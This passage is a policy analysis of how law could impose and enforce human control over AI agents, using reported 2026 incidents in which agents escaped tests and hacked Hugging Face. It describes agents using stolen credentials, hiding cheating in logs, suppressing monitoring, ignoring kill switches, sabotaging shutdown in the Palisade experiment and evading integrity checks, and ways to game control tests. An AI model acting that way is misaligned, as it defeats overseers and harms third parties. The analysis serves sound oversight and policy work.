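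Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report a flaw in their product within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting it. *Policy Pulse* noted in late July that the official reporting platform was not yet working. The duty began too late to apply to the Hugging Face attack. If a similar attack happened today, the maker of the package store might have to report the flaw through which the agents escaped, but the company running the agents would have no such duty.

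Even the maker's duty is uncertain in that case. The act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. When an agent escapes from a test, no malicious person is directing it, and one of the act's recitals excludes flaws found through good-faith testing. A court might still treat the attack as malicious based on what the agent did, since the maker's customers need a warning whether or not anyone intended harm.

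From December 2027, the act will also require products to minimise their negative effect on the availability of other devices and networks. Of the requirements in these laws, this comes closest to protecting third parties from an agent. It could apply to Comet, Perplexity's browser, if its agent overloaded an airline's website with requests. It wouldn't cover an agent that only copied the airline's files, because that doesn't affect availability. It also wouldn't cover an agent that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did, because that agent isn't a product on the market.

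Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them accurate, robust and secure, including against outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. If a criminal hides instructions in a job application that make a recruitment agent break into another company's computers, the provider may have breached Article 15. If the agent breaks in without outside interference, the article's cybersecurity requirement doesn't help much, because nobody has attacked the agent. The robustness requirement might, since it covers faults that arise when a system interacts with other systems. Like the human oversight rules in Article 14, these duties start in December 2027 for most high-risk uses.

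In the United States, CIRCIA requires a covered organisation that "experiences" a serious incident to report it within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and to preserve the relevant data, according to the U.S. Code. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) quotes an estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. The law exempts good-faith tests that the owner of the affected system requested, but Hugging Face had not requested one.

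None of this is in force yet. CISA sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October, and it was still under review in November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

CIRCIA could still apply to a developer, because a company can be the victim of its own agents. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over its package store. If CIRCIA's reporting rule had been in force and had covered OpenAI, and if the takeover was serious enough, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. CISA would then have had to check whether the incident was part of a continuing threat. It would have known that the agents were getting out, though not where they were going next.

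| Law | Duty on the victim | Duty on the product maker | Duty on the company whose agent broke in |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Secure its systems and report serious incidents | None as such | Only if it is covered and its own services suffer |
| Cyber Resilience Act | None | Report exploited flaws now; build secure products from December 2027 | Only if it also makes the product concerned |
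| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None | Make high-risk AI systems robust and secure, mostly from December 2027 | Only if it is the provider of a high-risk system |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Report serious incidents and preserve data | None as such | Only if it is covered and its own systems suffer |

None of the four laws requires a company to warn a stranger whose systems its agent has entered. A legislature could add that duty fairly easily, because it would not have to settle whether the company was at fault. The duty would work only if the company noticed the intrusion, so the legislature would also need to require monitoring.

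### Could the agent itself have legal duties?

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes a different approach. It argues that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that obey them. In high-stakes work, an agent would refuse to break important laws even if its user ordered it to. A law-following booking agent would recognise that guessing a password to the airline's staff portal is probably a crime, and look for a cheap fare elsewhere.

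Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. An agent could search for the current law and consult a lawyer in difficult cases. They worry most about governments' use of AI agents. A human official may refuse an unlawful order, but an obedient agent, which they call an "AI henchman", would carry it out. Legal immunity often prevents victims from suing the officials responsible.

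Placing duties on software would be a major change. A New York court held in 2014 that chimpanzees can't bear legal duties, and the law has treated machines the same way. O'Keefe and colleagues respond that the law once had to invent the corporation as a legal person too. Under their proposal, a court could also find that a company's agent had itself broken a duty and hold the company liable, much as it would for an employee.

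The most serious objection is that nobody can punish an agent. It owns nothing and can't fear prison, so its duties would mean little unless the law also made a person or company answer for them. A sceptic could reasonably ask why the law shouldn't regulate the developer instead. O'Keefe and colleagues partly meet this objection by proposing that developers be required to design agents that comply, in addition to holding people and companies liable. The agent's duties would then be a useful standard for the developer's work, but they would have force only if the developer were liable.

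The July attack also gives a practical reason to doubt that agents will obey the law by themselves. Some of the agents wrote that they probably had no permission, and the attack went ahead anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect agents to follow the law by default, which is why they want obedience to the law to be among an agent's "basic drives". OpenAI's later experiments are somewhat encouraging, since its product instructions and software prevented nearly all attacks on outside systems. But people added these safeguards around the model, so the results don't show that the model itself had learned to obey the law.

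Law-following agents would therefore add to human control without replacing it. People would still have to decide which country's laws an agent should follow and what it should do when the law is unclear. Before the Ninth Circuit's August ruling, for example, it was unclear whether an agent shopping on Amazon for a customer counted as hacking. People would also have to check whether the agent obeyed.

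Keeping an agent under human control can conflict with making it obey the law, because an agent that refuses illegal orders is partly outside its user's control. That is acceptable when the agent refuses to guess a password. It would be dangerous if the agent concluded that the law entitled it to keep running, perhaps because stopping halfway through a booking would break a contract. Developers would need to build agents that can decline a task on legal grounds but never resist a person trying to stop them.

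## Can human control be specified precisely enough to obey?

A legislature can specify most forms of human control precisely enough for a company to obey, but only if it states what each control must achieve and how to test it. Requiring control to be "effective", "appropriate" or "meaningful" does neither. Experiments show that people who supervise AI agents miss many of the agents' mistakes, so a law that merely requires someone to watch may achieve little. A duty to be able to shut a model down is among the easiest to test, provided the model can't access the shutdown control.

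### Words that don't tell an engineer what to build

Suppose an engineer has to make the recruitment agent comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee the agent "effectively", by means that are "appropriate and proportionate". She has to decide whether the agent should wait for approval before every email or only before a rejection, and how fast the stop button must work, but Article 14 doesn't specify either. California's SB 53 is similarly vague. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers some acts that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight", but it doesn't specify whether a manager who glances at a dashboard once an hour provides meaningful oversight.

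Lawyers can reply that the law often uses vague standards. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, though no statute lists every way of doing so. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court explained that economic regulation can be less precise than criminal law, partly because a business can ask the regulator what a rule means. In *Wyndham*, a data security case, the appeals court rejected a hotel company's argument that it had no fair notice of what the FTC expected.

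That reply works better for driving than for AI agents, because courts have decided many cases about careless drivers but almost none about careless supervision of an agent. An order also needs to be more precise than a general duty. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to run a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order didn't tell the laboratory what to do. A regulator that ordered a developer to restore "meaningful human control" could lose for the same reason.

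### What people miss when they supervise

Vagueness matters partly because research on automation bias suggests that even attentive people can supervise an agent badly. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

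Agents may make this worse because they hand over finished work that looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third it had a flaw that an automatic check caught, and in the rest it had a "silent" flaw that the check missed. The researchers had told all participants that the check covered only basic functions.

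The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent flaws that had a usable result. They missed 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code four or five out of five. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. But advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent flaws and beginners about 17 percent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

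A visible failure made people more careful, perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent flaws when the previous task had failed its check, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the flaw. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. The experiment was also artificial, since the researchers planted the flaws and nobody would lose money over a bug. But the tasks were short and the participants knew the researchers were recording them, which should have made supervision easier than in an ordinary office.

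Giving people a better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people and agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. One participant ordering a pizza read in the agent's log that the cart held three items and believed it, but the cart held two.

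The researchers then designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but improved their accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than users of the old display, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but a company that judged the display by its reviewers' confidence would have been misled about how well they caught errors.

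Some oversight works. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines websites designed to trick visitors, for instance into accepting a subscription. In the study, people watched an agent and approved or vetoed its actions. Their supervision helped the agent avoid the tricks but required extra mental effort.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the great majority of the evidence shows people can't provide the protection the policies promise. He also argued that the policies may do harm, because they create a false sense of security and make it harder to hold vendors and policymakers to account. Green would require agencies to produce evidence, before adopting an algorithm, that their form of oversight works.

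If a law nonetheless puts a named person in charge of an agent, that person may take the blame for failures she had no real chance to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. Her cases include Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. Public attention centred on the pilots' errors. The Arizona case fits the same pattern, because prosecutors charged the backup driver and not the company that built the self-driving system. A recruiter who has to approve 500 agent decisions in a morning could easily end up in the same position.

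### How many reviewers would it take?

The number of people needed to check everything an agent does follows from a simple formula:

*reviewers* = *actions* × *time per review* ÷ *time available*

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the July intrusion. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 147 hours. The actions span 9 to 13 July, so two reviewers at a time might have been enough to keep up. If the agents had taken all of these actions within 48 hours, or about one every ten seconds, keeping up would have required three reviewers at a time, and therefore at least nine employees on eight-hour shifts.

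OpenAI could easily afford that, so these figures don't show that human review was impossible. But they leave out most of the work. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take about 583 more hours to review at the same speed. Nobody knew in advance which agents would misbehave, so reviewers would have had to check all of them. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, put the number of agents OpenAI launched at about 10,000. If each took one action a minute, OpenAI would have needed 5,000 reviewers working at a time.

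Thirty seconds per action is probably also too short. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Checking a function differs from checking one command, but if each action took ten minutes to review, about 60 reviewers would be needed instead of three.

Most business agents are much easier to supervise. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A travel company could reasonably have someone check ten steps. But if an agent needed 200 approvals and each took 30 seconds, the customer would wait an extra hour and 40 minutes for her booking.

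### When AI systems do the watching

Painter told the Senate subcommittee on 30 September that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems because people often can't keep up with agents. Painter also urged companies and the government to publish more about how well safeguards work, Krishnan reports. Without that information, a legislature can't know what level of monitoring it could reasonably require.

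A person who sees only what an AI monitor flags still has some control, but how much depends on how good the monitor is. A company can measure this by having test agents misbehave on purpose and counting how many the monitor catches. A law could set a minimum for that count, which would be a better guide to human control than the number of people supervising the agents.

The monitor may lose one of its best sources of evidence, the agents' written reasoning. At the same hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo, how soon AI systems would communicate in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Liu reports that he was referring to an OpenAI model; researchers found last year that its reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. One could train other models to translate it, but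 Hobbhahn called that "a very brittle solution".

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expects the problem to grow. He describes a future in which people resemble the board of a company staffed by AI systems and rely on AI-generated explanations to know what is going on. In such a future, a law that requires reviewers to understand an agent's reasoning could become impossible to obey. A limit on what the agent's credentials can access would still work, because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the agent.

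### Turning a vague duty into a test

Supervision is only part of human control. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Besides watching agents live and reviewing the results, the developers set limits before an agent started and planned the work with it. A company can build and demonstrate several of these controls. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that companies let users see an agent's plan in advance, confirm risky steps, and pause the agent or take over from it. It also treats the ease of interrupting an agent as measurable.

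Take the duty in Article 14 that an overseer must be able to halt the recruitment agent "in a safe state". A testable version might read:

> Within 60 seconds of a stop command from an authorised person, the agent and every program it has started must stop sending messages and requests outside the operator's network. Every password and token the agent holds must stop working. Nothing it has scheduled may run. The operator must test this every month, at an unannounced time, while the agent is busy.

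The engineer now knows that she has to keep a list of every program the agent starts and be able to cancel its passwords from one place. An inspector can check the result with a stopwatch. If the agent later breaks into another company's system and keeps going for an hour after a stop command, a court can determine exactly when the operator broke the rule.

The new version also drops the reference to a *safe* state, so the agent could comply by stopping halfway through a batch of rejections, leaving the remaining candidates waiting. For an agent that adjusts hospital ventilation, stopping within 60 seconds might be the most dangerous option, so a legislature would need different versions for different uses. The 60-second limit is also arbitrary and may become outdated. If 700 agents each act every ten seconds, they can take 4,200 more actions in that minute, so a limit on further actions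 might be better than a limit on time.

A company could also obey the rule without being in control. The clock starts only when someone gives the command, so the rule wouldn't have shortened the time that OpenAI's models roamed the internet "unchecked for four days", as an opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu puts it. Starting the clock at the first alert would cover delays like OpenAI's slow response on 19 July, but it would give companies a reason to set their systems to issue fewer alerts.

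Even if a switch works in all of 100 drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of successful trials.) To show that a switch fails less than once in a thousand uses, a company would need about 3,000 drills without a failure, under conditions like those of a real emergency.

The same approach works for other controls, with similar weaknesses.

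| What the rule could require | How to test it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum time to stop | Unannounced drills on busy agents | Set alarms so that the clock rarely starts |
| Approval of a set share of high-risk actions | Count the approvals, and plant requests that a reviewer should refuse | Label risky actions as routine, or split one large payment into several small ones |
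| Limits on credentials | Try forbidden actions with the agent's own passwords | Let the agent ask a second agent with wider permissions |
| Complete logs | Compare the agent's log with a separate record of network traffic | Record everything in a form that nobody can search |

For approvals, the planted requests matter more than the count. Airports already test their staff by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Dissanayake and colleagues ran a similar test with flawed code, and their participants would have failed any reasonable standard. Counting keystrokes and clicks would be a poor substitute, because the people who fixed silent flaws went without typing for 62 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for those who missed them, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

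A fixed share of approvals could also be too strict for one agent and too lax for another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. A rule could therefore set the reliability target and let each company work out how much review its agent needs.

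Limits on credentials are probably the best place to start. The booking agent with a card capped at 600 euros can't spend 6,000, even if its user is too tired to check. An opinion piece in Common Dreams similarly urges Congress to regulate what agents may do in the real world as well as how intelligent they are. The July attack shows the limits of this approach, since the agents found and used other people's credentials. But the inspector in the table could have discovered beforehand that the agents could reach the internet through the package store.

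The logs need protection from the agents. According to Painter, the agents spent days in July trying to hide their cheating. A separate record of network traffic, kept where the agents can't reach it, would expose false log entries.

The law would still need a general duty of care alongside these tests, because a company could pass them all and ignore a danger that nobody had thought to test. With only a duty to act reasonably, engineers would again have to guess what the law requires. Safety law for cars and buildings generally combines specific tests with a general duty, and the same combination would suit agents.

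### "Meaningful human control" of weapons

Governments have argued over similar words for more than a decade. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on what the phrase means. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. That phrase has also lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

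In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define human control more precisely in its draft of the annual defence bill. Weapons systems would have to let people supervise them and intervene or end an attack, switch to manual control if the system fails, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record how each target was chosen. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. Engineers can use these requirements far more easily than the phrase "appropriate levels", but they would still need to know what counts as "adequate" data.

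The weapons debate also suggests why vague terms persist. Governments that disagree about how much freedom a weapon should have can all support "meaningful" control, but they would have to settle that disagreement to agree on a list of requirements. A policy is easier to change than a statute. On 5 June President Trump told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days as part of a drive to deploy AI faster (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The committee's text would write the directive's human oversight requirement into law.

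### Who would write the technical standards?

Legislatures rarely set stopping times. The EU left the details of Article 14 to harmonised standards, which are voluntary. Once the European Commission officially lists such a standard, authorities must presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers.

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI on ten subjects, including human oversight. They missed the original deadline of April 2025, which helped to delay Article 14. One of their drafts, prEN 18229-1, covers human oversight together with logging and transparency, which is sensible because overseeing an agent requires records of what it does. But the same standard has to apply to recruitment, exam grading and power grids, so it is more likely to give companies a method for choosing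 a stopping time than to specify a time.

The United States is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked the public how to secure AI agents. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* cites that request and calls for two sets of security standards, one for frontier developers and one for institutions that use agents. The standards the Stop Rogue AI Act would require from NIST also concern controls an inspector could test, such as revocable access.

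Researchers have also begun to grade failures of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its scale of loss-of-control risks. With a shared scale, lawmakers could require stronger controls after more serious failures, and courts would not have to decide each time what "loss of control" means.

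### Can a company shut down a model that resists?

A shutdown test on a cooperative agent shows little about an agent that is trying to keep running. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* warns that capable models could copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the kill switch, and reports that researchers have already caught models trying all three.

*Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), a paper from the nonprofit Palisade Research, describes the best-known experiment. A model worked through a series of simple problems until a notice warned that the computer would shut down before the model could finish. The model could edit the shutdown program. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged it, even when they were told not to interfere. The highest rate of sabotage was 97 percent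 of runs. The results varied greatly with the wording of the instructions, so they don't show that the models had a fixed wish to survive. The models may simply have been trying to finish the task.

METR later documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived the people running them, or both, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. One agent wrote an exploit that erased itself after running, to avoid a file-integrity check. If an agent hides what it is doing, people may never see a reason to shut it down, even if it wouldn't resist.

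Whether a company can comply with a shutdown duty therefore depends mainly on where the switch is. Palisade put it on a computer that the model controlled. A developer can instead cut off the model's computing power from a separate system for which the agent has no password. The agent then can't prevent the shutdown unless it breaks into that system too. OpenAI's agents took control of an internal host machine in July, so a company can't assume that its agents can't reach the switch.

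Shutdown is harder when agents have run programs outside the company's own computers. In July the agents ran programs at Hugging Face and on a machine belonging to a Modal customer. Cutting off the model at OpenAI would have stopped the agents from planning anything new, but programs they had already started elsewhere could have carried on. If an agent copied the model itself to an outside computer, the developer's switch wouldn't affect the copy, though there is no sign that this happened in July. Developers also can't shut down copies of models they have published for anyone to download, so a shutdown duty for those models makes sense only if it falls on whoever runs them.

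A legislature should therefore be careful with words such as "ensure" and "guarantee". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments. A law that demanded such a guarantee would put every developer in breach, or lead regulators to ignore the breaches. A developer could obey a narrower duty to keep the switch on a separate system, cancel the agent's credentials whenever someone uses the switch, and run regular drills in which a model is told to defeat it.

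Even those drills may become less reliable. Hobbhahn, Apollo's founder, warns in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse as models improve. If a model can tell a drill from a real shutdown, it might let the switch work in every drill and resist only the real shutdown. Engineers can reduce that risk by randomly shutting down agents that are doing real work, so that drills and real shutdowns look the same to the model.

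## Can duties of human control be enforced?

Regulators can enforce duties of human control against a few large developers, but in 2026 they depended heavily on those companies to tell them what had gone wrong. By early December there was no public report of a fine against any developer over an escaped agent, although California had sued OpenAI and the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Maximum fines also differ widely. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53 equals about ten minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum equals about eleven days.

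### Noticing the breach

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that notices an incident late can still report it on time. Anthropic found its April intrusion about three months afterwards and told the victims within days. If the intrusion had been reportable in California, a prompt report after the discovery would still have met the 15-day deadline. Victims can't be relied on to notice intrusions either, since two of the three in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing.

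Henna Virkkunen, the European technology commissioner, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

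Escapes may also become harder to detect. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A law that punishes only escapes can't be enforced against those that nobody detects. If the law also requires working monitoring, an inspector can test the monitors and find a violation before any agent escapes.

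### Tracing the agent to a company

Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until it and OpenAI compared the stolen credentials in their records. Anthropic's models left even less distinctive traces, because they got in the way many human intruders do. They used weak passwords and connections that required no login, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

A regulator could make that comparison routine. When a victim reports an unexplained intrusion, officials could send the stolen password or the attacker's network address to every large developer and require each to search its logs. This would work only if developers kept searchable logs, and it would miss an agent running on somebody's own computer.

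### Getting the evidence

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed about seven weeks later, alleges that the company responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to do so.

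No court has decided who is right, but the inquiry led OpenAI to admit more than 80 losses of control. The lawsuit should make it easier for the state to get the remaining information, since it can now demand documents and question employees under a judge's supervision.

The Commission has moved in smaller steps. Its power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent model developers a first "simple request for information" on 24 August, with extra questions under Article 55 for developers of the most capable models. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and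 which were in Europe.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

Companies may also challenge the duty to disclose. Elon Musk's xAI has sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Bahrad Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, xAI claims the law takes its trade secrets in breach of the Fifth Amendment and forces it to speak in breach of the First. He expects companies to use similar arguments against other transparency laws. These arguments should be weaker against a duty to report incidents to officials in confidence, because the company keeps its secrets from competitors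 and doesn't have to say anything in public.

### Proving which rule was broken

The EU has difficulty enforcing these duties because the AI Act excludes testing and research before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argues that the exclusion ends when a model escapes and affects the EU market, but some legal experts disagree. The official's reading makes sense as policy but has little support in the Act's text.

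The Commission has a safer argument over GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had put it on the EU market, the Commission could ask whether the company had properly assessed and mitigated its risks, without relying on a strained reading of the exclusion. But this argument would cover only the small share of agents that ran on that model.

The caption of California's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, but officials had already said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. So the first state lawsuit over the attack mainly uses laws much older than AI agents. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has said it was a mistake to choose a narrower law than his vetoed SB 1047, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t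 cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

An earlier complaint under SB 53 has led to no publicly reported penalty. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied (*OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law*, 2026). The group can't sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties.

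### What the fines would cost

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. A company at the bill's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine is about fifteen times that, so few companies of that size could keep defying an order for long.

The largest laboratories, however, earn tens of billions of dollars a year. A laboratory with annual revenue of $50 billion earns about $137 million a day, so the $20 million daily fine would take less than four hours' revenue. Any company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion earns more than the fine each day and could in theory pay it and keep operating.

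| Maximum penalty | Company earning $500 million a year | Laboratory earning $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million per violation | 17.5 hours' revenue | 10.5 minutes' revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation: $2 million a day | 1.5 times daily revenue | 21 minutes' revenue for each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order: $20 million a day | 15 times daily revenue | 3.5 hours' revenue for each day |
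| EU AI Act, model developers: 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 11 days' revenue | 11 days' revenue, or $1.5 billion |

The laboratory would have to defy an order for 75 days before the American fines reached the EU's maximum. South Korea's AI Basic Act is far weaker than any of these, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which the laboratory earns in about 13 seconds.

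Whether a fine deters a company also depends on the chance of having to pay it. In the simplest economic model, a company that cares only about money obeys if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of paying, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose the laboratory can save $10 million by leaving its test agents unmonitored. A single SB 53 fine wouldn't deter it even if the fine were certain. The EU's maximum would deter it if the chance of paying were greater than 1 in 150.

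Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of it, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 15. That may be hard to achieve when officials hear about incidents mainly from the companies.

Lawmakers can raise that probability by rewarding voluntary disclosure. The draft published by the U.S. House of Representatives directs officials setting a fine to consider whether the company disclosed its violation voluntarily. It also excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. That seems reasonable for a late form, but a technical defect that makes a switch fail could be what the law is meant to prevent.

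Other American proposals mostly use fixed sums too. The draft Great American AI Act would set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A Senate proposal described in Mondaq's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability* would fine advanced AI developers at least $1 million a day for skipping mandatory federal evaluations. Fines based on a percentage of revenue, like the EU's, would keep pace with the industry's growth.

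The result of California's lawsuit is harder to calculate. The state's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 losses of control would cost OpenAI at most $200,000 if each counted as one violation. But a court can also count misleading statements to the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky and change those practices.

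Losing customers could cost a developer more than a fine. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the laboratory with $50 billion in annual revenue earned a fifth of it in Europe, a ban on all its models would cost it about $27 million a day.

### Choosing the right tool

No single tool works at every stage. The table compares six of them, using the July attack as the test.

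| Tool | What it does best | Main weakness | Would it have helped in July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Find weak controls before anyone is harmed | The auditor may check only what the company has promised | Possibly, by finding the package store's internet connection |
| Inspections | Let officials see systems and logs for themselves | They need technical staff and the legal power to enter | Possibly, if inspectors had come after the May warnings |
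| Mandatory reports | Tell officials about incidents they can't see | The company must notice first | Yes, if the takeover of the package store had been reportable |
| Whistleblower protection | Reveals what managers miss or conceal | It may protect only some employees | Possibly, because staff saw warning signs from late May |
| Private suits | Compensate victims and bring out internal documents | The victim must know whom to sue and want to do it | Not at the time |
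| Emergency orders | Stop a continuing danger | Officials must know about it while it continues | No, because OpenAI learned of the intrusion after it had ended |

California began to regulate AI auditors when SB 813 and AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. But neither law requires developers to have their systems audited.

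Nine days later, Governor Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified kill switch. An on-site auditor would be more useful than one who visits once a year in a case like July's, when OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding the package store compromised.

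Employees may know about a danger before any auditor does. SB 53 protects those who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed the group of protected employees. OpenAI's security responders would probably qualify, but a researcher who happened to see agents exchanging messages through the package store might not. California's general whistleblower law protects employees more widely when they report suspected lawbreaking, but the researcher may not have known of any law the messages would break.

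An emergency order also depends on a working kill switch. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that one OpenAI agent got past several safeguards and failed to respond when a kill switch was activated. Informal pressure can sometimes achieve the same result as an order. The Trump administration urged Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to their most advanced models, according to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*. But a company can ignore such a request, and it has no clear way to appeal against one.

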